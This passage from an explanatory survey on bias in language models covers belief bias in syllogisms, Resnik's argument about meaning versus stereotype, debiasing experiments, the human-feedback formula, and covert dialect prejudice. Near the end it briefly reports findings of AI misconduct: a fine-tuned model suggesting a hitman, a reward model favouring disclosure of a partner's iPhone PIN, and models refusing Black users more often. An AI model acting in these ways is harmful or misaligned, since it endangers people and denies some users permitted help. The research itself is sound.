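The large gaps are misleading. The study counts conclusions made of nonsense words as unbelievable, so 58 of the 78 arguments in the "conflict" group are valid, against only 18 of the 82 in the other group. A program that called every argument invalid, whatever its content, would score 78% when logic and belief agree and 26% when they conflict, a gap of 52 points. Llama 3.2 3B came close to doing this. Gemma has a negative gap because it tended to do the opposite, accepting more than half of the invalid arguments as well.

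The results for the best models are more reliable, because a model that makes almost no errors can show little bias of any kind. Four of the 14 models had gaps below 2 points, so belief bias on short syllogisms is no longer a general feature of language models.

Weaker models still favour believable answers, and asking them to reason step by step does not always prevent this. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models often wrote seemingly logical steps towards the believable answer, even though the prompt told them to ignore plausibility.

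Plausibility seems to affect models' judgments of validity partly because models do not represent the two separately enough. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2026) found that the relation between the two representations predicts how strongly content affects a model's answers. Separating the representations inside the model reduced this effect and improved accuracy. Another remedy is to have a theorem prover judge validity instead of the language model. The system in *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) translates each argument into logical formulas for the prover to check. The plausibility of the argument's content does not affect this check, although the translation can still be wrong.

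### Swapping the fine-tuning data

Belief bias is one of many cognitive biases, which are systematic departures from rational judgement. Fine-tuning, the further training of a pre-trained model, might create such biases or only bring out those learned in pre-training. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) distinguished these possibilities by swapping fine-tuning data between models. They fine-tuned two pre-trained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two collections of instructions with answers, Tulu-2 and Flan. They trained each combination three times with different random seeds, which gave 12 fine-tuned models.

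They then measured 32 biases by comparing answers to paired prompts. To test anchoring, for example, one prompt asks what share of some resources to allocate, and the other first asks whether the share should be more than 74%. Scores run from −1 to 1, and a positive score means that the model leans the way people usually do. These are the average scores for belief bias on valid arguments:

| Pre-trained model | Fine-tuned on Tulu-2 | Fine-tuned on Flan |
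|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | −0.20 | −0.23 |
| T5-11B | 0.08 | 0.10 |

The direction of the bias depends on the pre-trained model, and it was the same in all 12 runs. Yet neither model had a clear bias of this kind before fine-tuning (0.04 for OLMo and −0.03 for T5). Fine-tuning brought out the bias, but the choice of data did not determine its direction.

Other biases were less stable. One combination scored −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27 for preferring the status quo when only the random seed changed. To compare all 32 biases, Itzhak and colleagues grouped the 12 models by pre-trained model, then regrouped them by fine-tuning data. They measured how distinct the groups were with the silhouette score, which is 1 for tight, well-separated groups and near 0 for overlapping ones. The score was 0.104 for grouping by pre-trained model, 0.028 for grouping by fine-tuning data and 0.014 for random groups. Pre-training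 therefore mattered more than fine-tuning data, but even the groups based on it overlapped heavily.

The main experiment uses only two pre-trained models, which differ in both architecture and training text, so it cannot show which difference matters. To save computing power, the researchers used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. They also cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. T5 had a belief-bias score of 0.10 after this lighter training, compared with 0.50 for the original, fully trained Flan-T5, so the experiment may understate the effect fine-tuning can have. However, six fully fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 and Mistral also grouped by pre-trained model, so LoRA alone is less likely to explain the result.

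The study says little about social bias. The average stereotyping score was close to zero in all four combinations, between −0.06 and 0.02.

Reasoning does not reliably remove cognitive biases either. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) compared reasoning models with similar models from the same families and found no reduction in bias. The researchers also tried to limit how long GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3 and Claude reasoned, but the limits worked only on Claude. Claude's biases were about as strong after several hundred tokens of reasoning as after none. This result is compatible with the drop in social stereotypes that Apsel and Jones found in an earlier Claude model, since post-training may have targeted stereotypes more than anchoring.

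### Familiar sentences or familiar situations

Beuls and Van Eecke do not find the syllogism results surprising, because a model trained to predict words should favour probable sentences as conclusions. They ask whether people and models make the same errors for different reasons, since a model may rely on familiar utterances while people may rely on familiar situations. They suggest testing this with experiments that vary the wording but describe the same situation.

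The invalid argument about students could end with "some students write essays" or with "a number of those who study author essays". A model that relies on wording should accept the second version less often, while one that relies on the situation described should accept both equally often. The experiment would also need valid arguments in the same unusual wording, because odd phrasing can make any argument harder to follow.

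In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) gave 142 people and 46 models short everyday scenarios with two possible completions, changing the situation while keeping most of the wording. Both people and models correctly answered that soup on the stove gets warmer when Ali turns on the stove. When the soup was on the table instead, both often failed to answer that it gets colder. People chose the right completion 71% of the time, compared with 87% for GPT-5.2 and 90% for DeepSeek-R1.

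People and models tended to fail on the same problems, even after the researchers adjusted for how common the three-word sequences in each problem were and how predictable its text was to GPT-2. The estimated link between human and model accuracy fell only from 0.027 to 0.026. Common word sequences are therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, although the two measures may not capture subtler effects of wording.

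Studdiford and Lupyan also disturbed individual neurons in the models. Neurons that responded to a scenario's specific content contributed more to the models' resemblance to people than neurons that responded to its abstract structure. The researchers conclude that people also rely heavily on pattern matching. But changing a stove to a table alters both the words and the situation, so the experiment does not settle Beuls and Van Eecke's question.

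Lampinen and colleagues suggest that models may have acquired belief bias by copying faulty arguments that people wrote, or by learning to expect believable statements because most text is believable. The second explanation could also apply to people, since most situations they meet are familiar. People learn language in shared situations and still accept believable but invalid arguments, so learning the same way would not by itself prevent this error in a machine.

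## Whether text alone can separate meaning from stereotype

A stereotype would do less harm if a model could distinguish it from the meaning of a word. Resnik (*Computational Linguistics*, 2025) argues that language models cannot do this, and that harmful bias is therefore inevitable in their current design. The argument depends on whether text shows which word patterns come from meaning, which from harmless facts, and which from facts that people should not use to judge an individual.

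### Three facts about nurses

Resnik reasons that a model has to capture much of what shapes human text to predict it well, such as grammar, everyday physics and people's beliefs. Some of those beliefs are stereotypes, and training a model to predict text rewards it for capturing them just as it does for capturing grammar.

Resnik illustrates the problem with three statements that are true of nurses in the United States today:

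| Statement | Why it is true | Acceptable basis for judging a person? |
|---|---|---|
| A nurse is a healthcare worker | It is part of what the word means | Yes |
| A nurse is likely to wear blue at work | Custom | Yes |
| A nurse is likely to wear a dress to a formal occasion | Most nurses are women | Often not |

Calling someone a nurse while denying that they work in healthcare would be a contradiction, but what nurses wear could change without changing the meaning of the word. In text, *nurse* occurs far more often near *hospital* than near *theater* because of what nurses are, and often near *she* because of who currently does the job. A model that learns only from co-occurrence receives both patterns as frequencies and extends them to related words. Resnik doubts that later training on human feedback can undo this.

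Resnik's general definition of bias, how close a system's output is to what it would produce without any input, does not separate meaning from stereotype either. Expecting a nurse to work in a hospital and expecting a nurse to be a woman are both leanings that exist before any input. The definition of harmful bias separates them, but only because someone has first listed the information the system should not use.

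The weak step in the argument is inferring what a model can represent from what training rewards. Resnik accepts that models learn grammar, even though next-word prediction does not label nouns and verbs. They learn it because grammar affects which word comes next. They could learn to separate definitions from stereotypes in the same way if the difference affects what people write.

### How text gives definitions away

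Text alone can separate one part of meaning, entailment, from stereotype. One sentence entails another if the second is true in every situation in which the first is true. "Kim is a nurse" entails "Kim works in healthcare" but not "Kim is a woman". *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen, 2022) proves that a perfect model of text contains enough information to identify entailments, given certain assumptions about the people who wrote the text.

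In the simplest version, authors choose at random among the sentences they believe to be true. A sentence x then entails a sentence y exactly when

p(xy) = p(xx)

This means that an author who has written x is as likely to continue with y as to write x again.

Suppose 16,000 authors each write two sentences about a different nurse called Kim. Each author knows four things: that Kim is a nurse, that Kim works in healthcare, whether Kim is a woman or a man, and whether Kim wears blue at work. In this invented example, 90% of the nurses are women and 80% wear blue. About 4,000 texts begin with "Kim is a nurse", and they continue as follows:

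| Second sentence | Texts |
|---|---|
| Kim is a nurse | 1,000 |
| Kim works in healthcare | 1,000 |
| Kim is a woman | 900 |
| Kim wears blue at work | 800 |
| Kim does not wear blue at work | 200 |
| Kim is a man | 100 |

Only the sentence about healthcare is as common as the repetition, because it is true of every nurse. "Kim is a woman" is less common because 100 of the texts are about men. The counts therefore separate the definition from the statistics, but not the harmless statistic about blue clothing from the one about gender, which people should often ignore. If 80% of the nurses were women, the sentences about gender and blue clothing would have identical counts.

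The proof also assumes that every possible situation occurs in some author's beliefs. If all the authors believed that nurses are women, "Kim is a woman" would also reach 1,000, and the test would count their shared prejudice as part of the meaning of "nurse".

Real authors do not pick true sentences at random, so Merrill and colleagues proved a second version for authors who follow Grice's maxims. These authors prefer sentences that tell the reader more and cost less effort. For them, x entails y when

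p(xy) / p(x$) = p(yy) / p(y$)

The dollar sign stands for the end of the text. The left side compares how often authors go on from x to y with how often they stop after x, and the right side makes the same comparison after y. The two are equal when adding y to x is as pointless as writing y twice. (A later correction notes an exception: the test can also come out positive for rare pairs in which the second sentence nearly contradicts the first.)

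Running this test by counting sentences would be impractical. Merrill and colleagues estimate that covering four-word sentences would take about 10 billion sentences, roughly the size of GPT-3's training data. Covering ten-word sentences would take about ten million times as many. A language model can estimate the probability of sentences it has never processed, but ordinary training does little to make its estimate of p(yy) accurate, since people rarely write the same sentence twice in a row. Simple models did identify entailments better than chance in an artificial language with seven utterances and simulated authors.

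### Real models and real authors

In *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024) applied the test to language models such as GPT-2 and Llama 2, using standard collections of sentence pairs. The scores identified entailment well above chance, and on the general collections the scores were more accurate for models that predicted text better. In one model, Pythia 12B, accuracy improved sharply after about a billion tokens of training.

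However, the test mostly worked in reverse. Entailed sentences scored higher than others, although writers who avoid redundancy should have little reason to write them. Merrill and colleagues think this is because people are more redundant than the theory assumes. For example, one reviewer, after complaining about a lemon in a beer, added "Not an orange- a lemon."

To measure this redundancy, the researchers searched several kinds of text for sentences that followed logically from the five before them. Such sentences made up 0.24% of those in Wikipedia and 1.88% of those in a collection of news articles. The researchers roughly estimated that authors who always avoided redundancy would write fewer than one such sentence in 10,000. Most of the examples repeated an earlier point or drew a conclusion from it.

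The reversal weakens the evidence about nurses. An entailed sentence stands out in the original test because writers have no reason to add it, but in the reversed test because it is likely to come next. A stereotype can also be likely to come next. The researchers did not compare definitions with stereotypes, so their results show that models are sensitive to entailment, but not that models would treat "Kim works in healthcare" and "Kim is a woman" differently.

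The 2022 paper also proves a more general theorem, that an ideal model of text contains enough information to recover any relation of meaning that affects what people write. The proof does not show how to recover it.

The theorem is about meaning, but similar reasoning applies to norms, since norms also affect what people write. People complain in print about strangers who took a female doctor for a nurse, but hardly anyone complains that a stranger took a nurse for a healthcare worker. Text therefore contains evidence about which assumptions people resent, and Resnik grants that a model can describe the difference when asked. The model may still make the resented assumptions when it judges a person.

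### Learning who believes what

A model might also learn that different authors hold different beliefs. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) argues that models infer, in a limited sense, an author's beliefs and aims from text, because these help predict what the author will write next.

Andreas tested the idea with an artificial encyclopedia. Some of its authors believed one set of statements, some believed another, and the rest believed both sets, contradictions included. A small network trained on 10,000 articles, each with ten statements, with no information about who wrote them. A simple classifier could identify the type of author with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state at the fifth token. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for one type, 89% of what it generated matched that type.

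Similar effects occur with real text. Researchers trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without the star ratings and found that a single neuron predicted whether a review was positive or negative with 92% accuracy. Setting that neuron's value by hand changed the tone of the reviews the network wrote.

Andreas describes another experiment in which models answered questions that have common but wrong answers on the internet. The models gave true answers to about 38% of the questions with an ordinary prompt. This rose to 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful Professor Smith, and fell below 20% when the prompt contained conspiracy theories.

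A model trained on text therefore does not have to repeat the most frequent claim. It could represent a stereotype as a belief of some authors, and write as an author who rejects it. But the text does not determine which author the model should imitate, so a prompt or later training has to. Even the Professor Smith prompt left 42% of the questions without a true answer.

Imitating a better author also fails when every author has the same blind spot. In the invented town, a careful newspaper might still mention a thief's origin more often when the thief is a newcomer. Andreas stresses that the experiments, all in English, found representations of only narrow parts of people's beliefs and aims, not a general model of the people who wrote the text.

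### Stereotyped and factual gender inside a model

Resnik does not accept a model's answers as evidence that it makes the right distinctions, because a model can describe African Americans in positive terms when asked and still discriminate against their dialect. Experiments on a model's internal states are better evidence, and two of them are directly relevant to the question.

In *Don't Forget About Pronouns*, Limisiewicz and Mareček (2022) distinguished factual gender, which is part of the meaning of words like *she* and *king*, from the gender bias that links a neutral word like *nurse* to women. They studied BERT and ELECTRA, small models that learn by filling in missing words. They trained a probe to rotate the models' embeddings into new coordinates, then used it to identify which coordinates carried factual gender and which carried bias. Between 18 and 80 coordinates carried bias,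 and some of these also carried factual gender.

The researchers then removed either all the coordinates that carried bias or only those that did not carry factual gender more strongly. To measure the effect, they calculated how far revealing a noun shifted the model's odds between *he* and *she*. These are the average squared shifts for BERT large, after they filtered its top two layers:

| Version | Neutral nouns, such as *nurse* | Gendered nouns |
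|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.099 | 1.363 |
| All bias coordinates removed | 0.015 | 0.267 |
| Coordinates mainly for factual gender kept | 0.020 | 0.755 |

Removing everything cut both the bias and the factual gender signal by at least 80%. The selective version also cut the bias by 80%, but it cut the factual gender signal by only 45%.

In *Dual Debiasing* (2025), Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil did something similar with Llama models, which predict the next word. They used prompts such as "The salesperson laughed because" to find stereotyped gender and "The king laughed because" to find factual gender. In Llama 2 13B, a few directions carried most of the factual signal, while many directions each carried a little of the stereotype.

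The researchers edited 12 layers of this model, erasing about 99% of the measured stereotype signal and 54% to 69% of the measured factual gender signal in each. The influence of stereotypes on the model's choice of pronoun fell by about half, from 0.244 to 0.119, and the influence of factual gender fell by about a third, from 0.322 to 0.206. A method that did not try to protect factual gender reduced the stereotype's influence further, to 0.098, but also reduced the influence of factual gender to 0.159. About half of the stereotype's influence on pronouns remained after the first edit removed nearly all of its measured signal, so the measure does not capture everything the model uses.

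These results count against Resnik's claim that text-trained models have no basis for telling such cases apart. Inside the models, gender that is part of a word's definition, as with "king", overlaps with stereotyped gender but is not the same. As with entailment, though, the distinction is between meaning and statistics, and it does not identify the stereotypes as something to avoid. The researchers used people's gender-stereotype ratings of 219 professions to decide what to erase. With a list of uniform colours, the same method could erase the harmless link between nurses and blue.

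### The octopus dispute

These experiments belong to a wider dispute about whether text can teach meaning at all. In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two people stranded on separate islands. The octopus learns to predict their messages and eventually takes the place of one of them. It can keep up small talk but fails when the other person asks for help against a bear, because it has never connected the words with the things they refer to. Merrill and colleagues quote Bender and Koller's conclusion that language modelling "cannot in principle lead to learning of meaning".

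Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill replied in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022) that much of meaning consists in how concepts relate to each other, which a model can learn from text. Entailment is one such relation, so the theorem supports their claim in the case of entailment.

Resnik takes the octopus debate to be about whether a learner can infer what is in people's heads from text alone. If it can, it will infer their prejudices along with their concepts, so proving that it can would not make models less biased. A model that understood the word *nurse* exactly as people do would also share their usual associations with it.

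Beuls and Van Eecke drew on Bender and Koller's argument to explain why models struggled with logical and pragmatic reasoning. In 2026, models built on text prediction proved major open conjectures in mathematics, so the claim that such models cannot reason is outdated. These proofs do not settle the question of bias, because correct reasoning from accurate statistics may still produce a stereotype, as when a guest assumes that a woman in a dress is a nurse.

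### Storing standing meaning separately

Resnik would rather change what models represent than correct their output. Resnik suggests that systems should represent a word's standing meaning, the part that stays the same across contexts, separately from what the word conveys in a particular context. The standing meaning of *nurse*, for example, includes healthcare but not gender.

Card and colleagues (2022) used this distinction to measure prejudice. They searched 140 years of American political speeches for passages that gave immigrant groups non-human properties, such as those of vermin or disease. The standing meaning of *Mexican* includes being human, so these properties can only come from the context.

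The proposal handles the definition of a nurse well, but nurses' blue uniforms and their gender both fall outside standing meaning. A system that judged people by standing meaning alone would lose much harmless knowledge, and one that also used other facts would need a way to exclude gender. Resnik imagines people writing rules that bar certain inferences from relying on certain categories of information. People then supply the norm, and the separate representation makes it easier to enforce.

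Whether a fact is acceptable to use also depends on the purpose. A hospital ordering uniforms in men's and women's sizes has good reason to consider how many of its nurses are women, but the party guest does not. Labeling the fact permanently as acceptable or unacceptable would be wrong in one of these cases, so a rule has to apply to the decision, as Karvonen and Marks's intervention on hiring models did.

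One objection to the paper is that models may have discovered the relevant distinctions. Resnik concedes that there is no proof they have not, but asks critics for a convincing counter-argument or for evidence beyond the model's own answers. The experiments on factual gender provide some evidence of that kind. Resnik would also want to understand the mechanism because it could show what problems to watch for, just as doctors who know how an immunotherapy works know to watch for autoimmune disease.

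Resnik also answers the objection that people are biased too, replying that developers can redesign a model and that people have long experience with human prejudice. Many Black parents in the United States, for example, prepare their children for encounters with the police. Nobody has comparable experience with language models. Resnik admits finding hardly any systematic studies of harm outside the laboratory, but points out that signs of potential harm are enough to delay a new drug.

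### What watching hospitals would add

Resnik's conclusion also assumes that models are general-purpose, learn from a huge, unsystematic sample of text, and receive no evidence from outside text. Resnik accepts that the conclusion could change if these assumptions did. The leading models now train on images as well, so the last assumption no longer holds for them.

A learner that watched American hospitals would find that most nurses are women and that many wear blue. It would observe both facts the same way, and nothing it saw would show that one of them is unfair to use. It would also have difficulty recognising that nurses work in healthcare by definition. It would never see a nurse at work elsewhere, but that might only be because it had watched nothing but hospitals. Text is more helpful here because people write definitions down.

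The learner's findings would also depend on where it looked. According to OECD figures cited by Limisiewicz and colleagues, women made up over 70% of doctors in Latvia, Lithuania and Estonia in 2021 but only 36% in the United States. A learner in Riga would therefore come to expect doctors to be women, while one in Chicago would expect them to be men. Both would be right about their surroundings but wouldn't have learned whether they should guess a stranger's job from the stranger's gender.

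More observation can even make the guess more tempting. Suppose that 6% of the women and 1% of the men at parties are nurses, and that the learner has to say which of two guests, a woman and a man, is a nurse when exactly one of them is. The odds that it is the woman are

(0.06 × 0.99) / (0.01 × 0.94) ≈ 6.3

Choosing the woman is right about 86% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Watching a thousand more parties would only make the learner surer of these figures. A norm against guessing from gender makes the learner's answers less accurate, so a learner that aims only at accuracy has no reason to adopt it, however well it sees.

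Philosophers usually credit David Hume with the point that facts about how things are do not by themselves imply how anyone ought to act. A learner can still observe people's norms. If it watched the guests' reactions as well as their clothes, it could learn that people take offence at certain assumptions, just as a language model can learn this from text. But a learner whose only goal is prediction would treat the offence as just another event to predict.

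People's objections to a stereotype can change the learner's behaviour only if the learner has a goal that those objections hinder. Human raters can supply such a goal during post-training by marking down answers that rely on stereotypes. A conversation partner can supply one by refusing to continue until the learner drops the assumption. In both cases the learner acquires the norms of the people who respond to it.

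## What human feedback after pre-training changes

Human feedback is the closest most chatbots come to interaction during training. People compare a model's answers, and developers use those comparisons to adjust its weights. If learning from text alone causes bias because it involves no contact with people, even this limited contact should make some difference.

### From ranked answers to new probabilities

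Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, as three steps. First, developers train the pre-trained model on good example answers. The model then writes pairs of answers to many prompts, and people mark the answer they prefer in each pair. Developers fit a second network, the reward model, to these choices. It gives each answer a number r, the reward, such that

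P(people prefer answer 1 to answer 2) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

If two answers have the same reward, people should prefer each half the time. If the rewards differ by 1, people should prefer the one with the higher reward about 73% of the time.

In the third step, developers train the language model to earn high rewards, with a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. For a given prompt, they look for the probabilities P_new that maximise

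average reward under P_new − β × D(P_new ‖ P_old)

P_old is the set of probabilities after the first step, D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence that Resnik used to define bias, and β is the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the model could give the same high-scoring answer every time, or start producing gibberish that the reward model scores highly.

The solution has a simple form. As a sum over all possible answers y, the quantity to maximise is

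Σ P_new(y) × [ r(y) − β ln( P_new(y) / P_old(y) ) ]

Dividing by −β turns it into a quantity to minimise:

Σ P_new(y) × ln( P_new(y) / [ P_old(y) × exp(r(y)/β) ] )

The terms in square brackets are not probabilities, because they need not add up to 1. If Z is their sum, dividing each by Z gives a proper set of probabilities:

P*(y) = P_old(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The quantity to minimise is now D(P_new ‖ P*) − ln Z. Z does not depend on P_new, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero when P_new equals P*. So the new probability of an answer is proportional to the old one times exp(r/β). Z is the same for all answers to a prompt, so it cancels when we compare two of them:

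new odds = old odds × exp(difference in reward / β)

Suppose a model prefers a stereotyped answer to a neutral one by 4 to 1. If both answers earn the same reward, the odds stay at 4 to 1. To make them even, the neutral answer must earn β ln 4 more than the stereotyped one, which is about 1.39β. Because differences in reward reflect how often people prefer one answer to the other, we can also calculate how often raters would have to choose the neutral answer:

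| Penalty strength β | Extra reward needed | Comparisons the neutral answer must win |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.14 | 53.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 66.7% |
| 1 | 1.39 | 80.0% |

Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summaries. At 0.1, a slight preference among raters is enough to cancel the stereotype. If raters chose the neutral answer 75% of the time, the model would become more than 14,000 times as likely to give that answer as the stereotyped one. Such feedback can therefore outweigh what a model learned in pre-training, but only where raters prefer one answer to the other.

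The formula describes an ideal end point. In practice, all of a network's answers depend on the same weights, so training on one subject can affect others. Resnik cites an experiment in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write malicious code, and one of the models then suggested hiring a hitman to a user who was fed up with their husband. Still, the formula may explain why post-training left the stereotyped sentences in Yahia and colleagues' study about as probable as before, because raters may seldom compare answers that differ in how stereotyped they are.

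### Judging people by their dialect

Raters compare two answers to the same prompt, so they cannot see that a model would have answered differently if the prompt had been written in another dialect.

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, tested for this kind of bias by adapting a method from sociolinguistics in which people hear recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers. They replaced the recordings with 2,019 tweets in African American English and translations of them into Standard American English. One tweet began "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation had "I am" in place of "I be".

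The researchers put each text into prompts such as "a person who says ... tends to be" and compared the probabilities of adjectives such as *intelligent* and *lazy*. The prompts never mentioned race. Because speakers of different dialects may write about different things, the researchers also used unrelated tweets in the two dialects. The results were similar overall. They tested 12 versions of five models, the newest of which was GPT-4.

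The adjectives came from a series of studies, begun in 1933, that asked Americans to describe ethnic groups. GPT-2 and two other older models linked African American English most strongly with words such as *ignorant*, *lazy* and *stupid*, which were also among the top five for African Americans in 1933. Across the models, the associations with the dialect were more negative than any the human studies had recorded. But when the prompt named African Americans, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced only positive adjectives.

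The dialect also affected the models' decisions. They associated its speakers less with jobs such as professor and psychologist than with jobs such as cook and guard. In imaginary trials in which the defendant's text was the only evidence, they convicted 68.7% of speakers of African American English and 62.1% of speakers of Standard American English. When the prompt stated that the defendant had committed first-degree murder, they chose the death penalty for 27.7% and 22.8%, respectively. Tests with Appalachian English and with garbled text indicated that a general bias against non-standard writing could not adequately explain the associations.

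Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which was not trained on human feedback, with its successor GPT-3.5, which was. The table gives the average favourability of the five strongest associations, on a scale from −2 to 2.

| What the prompt contains | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The name of the group | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| Only the dialect | −1.15 | −1.03 |

The improvement in the first row is statistically significant, while the small change in the second could be due to chance. Hofmann and colleagues conclude that feedback widens the gap between open and hidden prejudice. Here it improves the open associations, with no clear sign that it makes the hidden ones worse. They explain that developers know about open racism and train against it, but common feedback datasets contain no examples that would teach a model to treat speakers of the two dialects equally.

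### Controlled training and newer models

GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 may differ in more than feedback. In *Aligning to What?*, Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled test by training Llama 3 8B on human preferences for helpful and harmless answers. They used three training methods and measured the model's associations before and after. Open associations shifted more easily than hidden ones, whose overall pattern hardly changed with any method. Training longer, using other preference datasets or starting from Mistral 7B instead made little difference.

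The hidden pattern in Llama 3 was also less one-sided than the one Hofmann and colleagues found. When the texts had the same meaning, the model linked African American English with both very negative and very positive traits, and Standard American English with neutral ones. With unrelated texts, it linked African American English with less prestigious jobs.

Training on example answers first, as developers usually do, made the associations harder to change. The average change in how strongly the model linked traits with the dialect fell from 0.175 to 0.053. Barnhart and colleagues conclude that current feedback methods are inadequate for hidden bias, and their experiments support this for general-purpose feedback. Even when they translated the preference data into African American English, raters' choices were about which answer was better, never about whether two speakers deserved the same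 judgement.

In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) tested three post-trained models from 2024: Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small version of GPT-4. The models rated the same 2,019 pairs of tweets from 1 to 5 on traits such as intelligence, rudeness and incoherence. When rating each tweet separately, all three scored the standard versions as more articulate, by 0.59 to 0.69 standard deviations of the difference between paired scores.

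Showing both versions together made the gaps larger for most traits. The gaps grew by 52% on average in DeepSeek-V3, but Llama models did not consistently show this increase. An employer who asks a model to choose between two applicants would create a similar comparison.

When the tweets appeared together, labelling the dialect often widened the gaps further. This doesn't necessarily contradict the improvement in open bias that Hofmann and colleagues found, because the tests differ. Kondapally and colleagues named a dialect and asked about a tweet, while Hofmann and colleagues named a group and asked about people. A model could rate a tweet as incoherent partly because it interprets the dialect poorly.

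Kondapally and colleagues also tried to teach Llama 3.1 8B equal treatment by training it to give both versions of a tweet the score it had originally given the standard version. When the model then rated tweets separately, the gap shrank for about half of the traits, including laziness and incoherence, but grew for others, such as rudeness. The results were also mixed when it rated the tweets together. This was a small experiment with one model and about 1,600 training pairs, but it suggests that equal treatment is harder to teach than the formula implies.

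No one seems to have repeated the job and trial experiments on models from 2025 or 2026. The closest evidence is about how models treat their users. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) found that two open models from 2025 refused requests more often when users said they were Black than when the request was in African American English.

### Where feedback has reduced bias

OpenAI has measured a clear improvement in how its models treat users with different names. ChatGPT can store a user's name, which often indicates gender and sometimes ethnicity. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) gave the models the same requests under different names and had another language model judge whether the differences between the answers reinforced a harmful stereotype. To allow for random variation, they subtracted the differences that ran against the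 stereotype.

The rate for gender was below 0.1% on random English requests. It was highest for open-ended tasks such as writing a story, where it exceeded 2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Across four models and tasks, the bias was roughly 3 to 12 times smaller after reinforcement learning than before.

In one example, the request was "What is 44:4". Before reinforcement learning, GPT-4o mini gave a user named Melissa an answer about adults and infants, and gave a user named Anthony an answer about chromosomes and genetic algorithms. After reinforcement learning, it gave both users the correct answer, 11.

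The example suggests that part of the improvement may come from accuracy, because a name is less likely to change a model's answer when the model has learned the correct one. It also shows that feedback can reduce a bias that nobody states openly, since a name only indirectly indicates gender. But the study did not vary the users' writing style, so it does not cover dialect. The judging model's ratings matched human ratings closely on gender but less closely on race, so the racial results are less certain.

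### Resnik's objections to feedback

Resnik doubts that feedback can solve the problem, partly because so few people provide it. In Resnik's view, feedback replaces the unexamined biases of the many people who wrote the training text with those of a much smaller group. For its InstructGPT models, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, most of them English speakers, and selected them partly by how often they agreed with the researchers (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). What these contractors find offensive may be acceptable in another setting, such as a conversation within a marginalised group.

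A small group of raters has some advantages, however, because developers can find out who the raters are, publish their instructions, and change both the raters and the instructions. They cannot do this with the people who wrote the text on the web. The InstructGPT paper suggests giving more weight to raters from a minority when an answer affects that minority. Some of Resnik's readers replied that every judgement comes from some point of view, so feedback can only exchange one set of biases for another. Resnik is sympathetic to this view and wants developers to state and defend the norms they choose.

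Resnik also objects that norms change. During the Great Depression people looked down on those who wore glasses, and in 2017 American norms about disclosing sexual harassment shifted within weeks, whereas companies usually release models several months to a year apart. But changing norms affect pre-training text even more, because it contains decades of older attitudes. Developers can collect new feedback without repeating pre-training, so changing norms are a reason to update feedback often.

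Resnik's third objection is that developers cannot change a model too much, because they want to remove harmful associations but keep everything else it learned at great expense. The penalty limits this change, but the formula shows that the penalty alone need not preserve a stereotype. At a typical strength, even a small difference in reward outweighs odds of 4 to 1. Post-training also changes models substantially in practice, as Wang, Shen and Thaler's comparison of hiring decisions before and after it showed.

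That example also supports Resnik's wider point that reducing bias is like squeezing a balloon, which bulges somewhere else. The same training increased the penalty for disabled candidates. Developers cannot see how feedback has changed a model's internal structure, so they find a new bias only if they test for it. Tests of word associations revealed one such bias in GPT-4, which had done well on direct questions about stereotypes.

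### Biases that feedback adds

A reward model can have its own biases, which training then passes on to the language model. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. They used software to translate the prompts and answers into African American English. The reward models picked the better answer 4 percentage points less often, on average, in the translated versions. The drop was statistically significant for 12 of the 17 models.

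In one case, a user asked for a partner's iPhone PIN. The reward model correctly preferred a refusal when the question was in standard English, but it preferred an answer that supplied a PIN when the question was worded "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

All 17 models also scored answers in standard English higher than their translations into African American English, even when the prompt was in African American English. A language model trained on such scores would learn to answer speakers of the dialect in standard English. Whether this is harmful depends partly on what those speakers want. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American English rated a chatbot that used the dialect as less trustworthy than one that used standard English.

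The translations may have contributed to the low scores. Two programs produced them using fixed rules, and speakers of the dialect found the output of one program only moderately natural. Mire and colleagues also scored 2,365 pairs of texts written by people. Six reward models scored the standard versions higher, nine scored the dialect versions higher, and two showed no reliable difference. But these texts were mostly tweets without a prompt, which reward models don't normally score. The evidence that reward models generally score the dialect lower is therefore weaker than the first test suggests.

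Reward models have other tendencies that raters may never have intended. Mire and colleagues mention earlier findings that these models score longer answers higher and expressions of uncertainty lower. Penalising uncertainty could make stereotyping worse, because "I can't tell" is often the right answer when a question gives no information about a person.

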